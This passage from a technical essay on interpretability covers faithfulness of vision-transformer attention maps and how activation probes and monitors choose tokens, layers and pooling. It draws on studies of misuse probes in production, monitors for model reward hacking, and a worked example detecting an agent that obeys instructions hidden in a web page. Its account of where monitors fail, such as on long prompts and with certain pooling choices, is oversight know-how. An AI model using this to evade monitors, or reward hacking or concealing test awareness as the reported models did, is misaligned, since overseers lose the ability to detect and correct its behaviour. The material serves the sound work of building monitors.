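Even then, the map would correctly show only which final patch vectors the summary used, and those vectors could contain information from anywhere in the image. In the masking experiments on lazy aggregation, the classifier could do without the pixels of the patches most similar to [CLS]. Lappe and Giese recognise the problem and suggest also training patches to stay similar to their neighbours, as *SINDER* does. So far, SINDER's method has only been used to repair an existing model by fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset.

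The loss in accuracy is uncertain. In the CaiT experiments, adding [CLS] late did not reduce ImageNet accuracy in a small network trained on labels, but it made a larger network trained with DINOv2 somewhat worse. Nobody has reported this comparison at the giant size, where the assumption fails most clearly. Lappe and Giese note that earlier studies associate simple last-layer representations with better performance, which is a reason to expect some loss there. They call for a comparison of matched models to settle the question.

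Giving up registers also has a drawback, unless something else keeps the patches clean. Ma and colleagues measured how often an object-finding method located an object when it used features from the giant DINOv2 model. Their "surgery" uses 500 images to find directions in the value matrices that contribute strongly to the value vector of [CLS], then reduces the components of the patches' value vectors along those directions. It also stops patches from attending to [CLS].

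| Giant DINOv2 model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 52.4% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Trained with registers | 64.8% | 67.6% | 52.3% |
| No registers, after surgery | 65.3% | 69.0% | 55.3% |

They chose the best settings for each method on each benchmark, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. Still, registers don't seem necessary for good patch features at this size, though Ma and colleagues repaired trained models and left training from scratch for later because of the expense. Their method also keeps [CLS] and its skip connection in every layer, so it could improve the patches and leave the attention map just as unfaithful. The separate weights in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* could do the same, since they improve segmentation without limiting what [CLS] carries forward.

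A ban on registers would also rule out designs such as VGGT-Ω, which uses them to pass information between images. That is a lot to give up for a more accurate picture of one layer. Anyone who needs to explain an existing model can run the cut-off test first. If the patch-only output closely matches the full output, including the skip contribution, the attention map is a fair summary of the last layer. Otherwise, they can find out more directly which regions mattered by masking parts of the input image and measuring how the output changes.

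## Where should a probe or monitor read from?

The best place for a probe depends on its purpose. A probe that flags harmful requests needs to read from a place where harmful and harmless requests produce different activations, whether or not the model uses that difference. If researchers want to show that the model acted on some information, they have to intervene on the model to find where it uses that information. These places can differ. In the counting network, probes read the count best from a middle-layer [CLS] token that did not yet affect the answer.

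### Predicting a property or explaining an action

Joshi and colleagues distinguish questions about single cases from questions about prediction or the average effect of an intervention. An example of a single-case question is which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. People who investigate an alarm about one conversation often want to know this, and they can't work it out from an average effect over many prompts.

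Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied whether models trained on images and text draw on their visual training when they reason about text alone. Their results are an example of how what can be predicted from a model's vectors can differ from what the model uses. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they found the direction between the average vector at text positions and the average at image positions, then removed it from every token's vector. At layer 8 of 36, this cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82% to about 7%, while accuracy on a logic puzzle about who is lying rose by 2 points. None of 100 random directions had a comparable effect.

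They also tested whether the same direction could distinguish two other tasks: following movement instructions on a grid and evaluating true-or-false expressions. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the probe reads at layer 8 | Accuracy at telling the tasks apart |
|---|---|
| The causal direction alone | 0.540 |
| One random direction alone (average) | 0.825 |
| The full vector | 1.000 |

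Random directions do well because the two tasks use very different words, which affect the whole vector. Anyone choosing a direction by its accuracy would have rejected the causal one.

The comparison is loose, though, because the intervention and the probe used different pairs of tasks, and removing the direction hardly affected the grid task in this model. A direction can also matter within a task without distinguishing that task from another. Running the probe on coloured objects and the liar puzzle would be a fairer test.

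BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, showed the opposite mismatch. In a late layer, a probe on a single direction from its image-interpreting side distinguished the grid task from the true-or-false task with an accuracy of 0.729, but removing that direction had no reliable effect on the difference between the tasks.

A probe can even find information in a model's vectors that the model fails to turn into a correct answer. In Emu3, a probe could tell whether a series of moves ended ahead of or behind the starting point with 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. When asked whether the moves led back to the start, Emu3 answered correctly only 12% to 18% of the time. That is far below guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

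### Does reading the original computation help?

A probe that reads the computation behind a behaviour might be more reliable than one that detects words that happen to accompany it, but there is little evidence for this.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a monitor gains from access to the exact run that produced a behaviour. A model answered two-choice questions with and without an intervention, such as a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in data it had retrieved. The monitor had to predict whether the intervention had changed the answer. It consisted of small extra weights that switched on after the conversation, so the model could read its own stored keys and values and report on its behaviour.

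They trained one monitor on the original conversation and others on altered versions run through the same model. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the *original* run. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| What the prediction uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
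|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text packed into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Only the gap between the two answers' scores | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Keeping the exact words added 0.06 to 0.09, while access to the original run added at most 0.014 over the best altered version. In some models, the gap between the two answers' scores did nearly as well as a trained monitor, so it is a useful baseline for any new probe.

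The original run helped more in conversations where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. The meaning of the text is a poor guide to what the model did in these conversations, so this result is the best evidence for reading the model's own computation.

But the experiment doesn't measure how well a monitor handles new kinds of input, because Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested each monitor on the same version of the text. The altered versions also gave the monitors internal vectors from the same model, so the small gain shows only that the exact run adds little. How much internal vectors add over text remains open, though Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones.

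Causal evidence doesn't guarantee robustness either. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle on different data. A direct test would compare how much accuracy two probes lose on unfamiliar inputs. Both would be equally accurate on ordinary inputs, but one would be restricted to directions whose removal changes the behaviour. Developers should measure each probe's robustness instead of inferring it from where the probe reads.

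### Which token?

In a language model with a causal mask, a probe or monitor can't learn anything about the prompt from the start token, because that token's vector is the same for every prompt. In a model without a start token, the first position holds information about only the first word or piece of a word.

The last token is the only one that can carry information from the whole prompt, and Zhang and colleagues placed their probes there. But its vector may leave out information that isn't needed to predict the next word. Information from earlier tokens can also take many layers to reach it. In the swapping experiment on capital cities, the models still relied on the country's own token for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, so a probe on the last token in an early layer could miss the country.

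If a vision transformer's classifier reads only the final [CLS], that token is the natural choice for predicting the classifier's output. In the middle layers, a probe on [CLS] can still predict the image's class well, but the network can rebuild the token's contents from the patches, so the probe may be reading a copy that later layers overwrite. A probe for general appearance that reads only the patches can miss some of what registers hold, such as colour. Giving the probe [CLS], the patch average and each register as separate inputs avoids guessing which one matters.

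When patch vectors are averaged, a few long ones can outweigh the rest. Suppose an image has 256 patches. Five have vectors of length 500 that all point the same way, and the other 251 have vectors of length 50 that point in unrelated directions. The five contribute a vector of length 9.8 or so to the average, while the other 251 together contribute one of about 3.1. A linear probe can learn to subtract the five if they are the same in every image, but it can't do this reliably if their number varies.

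Start tokens cause a related problem, because their share of the average depends on the length of the text. If a linear probe gives the start token a score of −200, that token contributes −2 to the average over 100 tokens, but only −0.02 over 10,000. A probe trained on short prompts would learn to add about 2 to compensate, so it would score long prompts almost 2 points too high. Leaving the start token out of the average, or rescaling every vector to the same norm first, removes this error.

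### Combining the tokens

Most monitors have to turn many token scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared ways of doing this for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Let $s_j$ be the probe's score for token *j* out of *n*. The main options are

$$\text{mean} = \frac1n\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{attention} = \frac{\sum_j e^{u_j}s_j}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},$$

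where $u_j$ is a second learned score that determines how much weight the token gets. A moving average updates a running score at every token, $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$, and the monitor takes the highest value it reaches. With α = 0.5, each new token counts for half. Another option is to average the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, harmful ones score 5, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. One prompt contains ten harmful tokens in a row. Another is harmless but has one token that also scores 5. For attention, $u_j = 5$ for tokens that score 5 and $u_j = 0$ for the rest.

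| How the monitor combines scores | Ten harmful tokens in 1,000 | Ten harmful tokens in 100,000 | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 2.60 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Moving average, highest value | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Highest plain average over ten tokens | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.66 |

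The mean misses the harmful passage in both prompts. Attention detects it among 1,000 tokens but not among 100,000, because the passage's share of the attention shrinks as the text grows, as it does for an attention sink with a fixed score. The maximum detects the passage at any length, but it also flags the stray token. If one harmless token in 10,000 gets a high score by accident, a maximum would wrongly flag about 1% of 100-token prompts and nearly all 100,000-token prompts.

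Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost over ten times as much for similar results. Attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts, probably because with more tokens, a harmless one is more likely to get both a high weight and a high score. Their MultiMax probe has several heads, and it adds up the highest token score from each. It generalised to long prompts better than averaging did.

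The probe they selected takes the highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens. In the invented example, the stray token still affects this probe's score, but a trained probe can learn to give such tokens little weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in graph neural networks, where attention is sharper than averaging and keeps more information than taking the maximum.

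Kramár and colleagues needed varied training data as well as a suitable way of combining scores. They also trained each design from many random starting points, because results varied considerably from one to another. A small difference between two pooling methods could therefore come from the starting point.

### Which layer, and how many?

Testing a probe at every layer does not always narrow the choice of where to read from. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full vector distinguished the grid task from the true-or-false task perfectly at all 32 layers. But in Zhang and colleagues' main scan, removing the direction between text and images at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the grid task by 27.6 points, while removing it at layer 20 had no detectable effect.

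The best layer also depends on the property. On the grid task alone, probes of most models worked best at the very first layer for whether the moves ended ahead of or behind the start, but in late layers for the distance from the start. Before any attention step, the last token's vector can't contain information about earlier moves, so "first layer" presumably means that layer's output. A probe that early may be picking up which words the prompt contains, without the model having worked out the route.

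A layer that works well in one model also doesn't necessarily work well in a larger model from the same family. The direction between text and images mattered in the early layers of Chameleon-7B, but had its strongest effects in the middle and final layers of the 30B model. Zhang and colleagues initially found no effect in the larger model because they had calculated the direction without passing real images through the model.

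Kramár and colleagues read a single middle layer, which keeps the probe small. Oldfield and colleagues' monitor can draw on every layer, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the extra layers help. Reading more layers also gives a probe more ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. Joining four layers with 5,000 numbers each gives a linear probe 20,000 weights to learn instead of 5,000. It makes sense to start with one layer and keep additional layers only if they improve performance on data unlike the training set.

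A monitor can also read individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is, so a researcher can read the neuron and intervene on its output at the same place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models without training a classifier. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

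### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive mainly for their low cost, since they read internal vectors that the model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes classified these requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

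Probes work better still as a first filter. With two thresholds, a system can accept the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and consult a language model only in between. If the system consults the larger model on a share *r* of prompts, the average cost per prompt is

$$c = c_{\text{probe}} + r\,c_{\text{LLM}} .$$

In their tests, a system that combined the probe with Flash, using Flash on only about 2% of prompts, beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Using Flash on 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

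*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares the designs that three laboratories have described. None of these designs relies on a plain average over the whole conversation.

| Laboratory | What it computes from each token | How it combines tokens | What each training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CC++) | a linear score | rolling or moving average | one turn |
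| Google (Gemini) | output of a small neural network | attention within a sliding window, then the maximum | the whole exchange |
| OpenAI | output of a small neural network | attention that fades with distance | one turn |

A label for a whole exchange doesn't indicate which part was harmful, so a probe trained on such labels has to learn that itself. The paper's own monitor is trained on labels for chunks of long sessions in which a model works as an agent, and it carries information forward from one chunk to the next.

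Other monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. This is enough to flag the behaviour, but detection alone doesn't establish that the model represents its behaviour as cheating, which the word "know" in the title suggests.

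Some tools describe a vector in words instead of checking it for one property. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an internal vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Because training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Even an accurate description shows only what the vector contains, and someone still has to choose which token and layer to read.

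Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is putting more effort into internal monitoring because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal vectors.

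### Choosing a location step by step

Suppose a developer wants to detect when an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. The agent's model has 40 layers and a start token. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Sweep positions and layers.** The developer collects 4,000 conversations, in half of which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, and keeps the web pages in the training and test sets separate. At every fourth layer, they train probes on single tokens and on several kinds of pooling. They also train a text-only classifier, to see whether internal vectors add anything.

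2. **Intervene at the best places.** The developer pairs conversations of equal length, one in which the agent obeyed and one in which it didn't. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, they replace a token's vector *h* with
$$h' = h + (\tilde h\cdot\hat w - h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$
where $\tilde h$ is the vector at the same position in the other conversation. This exchanges only what the probe reads. For pooled probes, they do it at every token in the pool. They then count how often the agent's action switches, and repeat the test with random directions, scaled so that the vectors move equally far.

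3. **Test on shifted data.** They run the same probes, without retraining, on pages 50 times as long as those in the training set. They would also try other languages and other kinds of instruction.

| Where the probe reads | AUROC, ordinary pages | Actions switched by the intervention | AUROC, long pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token, layer 20 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Mean of all tokens, layer 16 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.72 |
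| Highest average over ten tokens, layer 16 | 0.94 | 7% | 0.90 |
| Last token, layer 28 | 0.91 | 46% | 0.86 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.88 | not applicable | 0.81 |

Random directions switch 2% of actions. The mean performs best on ordinary pages, and a developer who ran only a sweep would have chosen it, but it does worse than the text-only classifier on long pages. The developer should use the ten-token average at layer 16 to raise alarms, and the last token at layer 28 for evidence that the agent acts on what the probe detects. The weak effects at layer 16 don't prove that the model doesn't use the information there, because it may use other directions or have a backup. The next test would be to exchange several directions at once.

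The developer still has to set a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the behaviour, 100,000 conversations contain 100 real cases. A threshold that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Only about 4% of the alarms are correct, so it is better to send the 2,088 flagged conversations for closer review than to block them automatically.

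4. **Repeat after retraining.** Further training can leave a causal direction in place or change its effects. Zhang and colleagues took a direction from Qwen3-VL-8B and removed it from Qwen3-8B, the related text model. It still harmed the spatial task much more than the control, but it also lowered accuracy on every task by about 5 points, which it didn't do in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the invented example, the developer fine-tunes the agent and finds that the old ten-token probe's AUROC has dropped from 0.94 to 0.81. Refitting it at layer 16 brings it back to 0.91, and a new sweep finds 0.94 at layer 20. Exchanging the last token's old direction at layer 28 now switches only 12% of actions, while a newly trained direction at layer 24 switches 44%. The developer can keep the design of the monitor, but has to move it to layer 20 and use layer 24 for any claim about what the retrained agent acts on.
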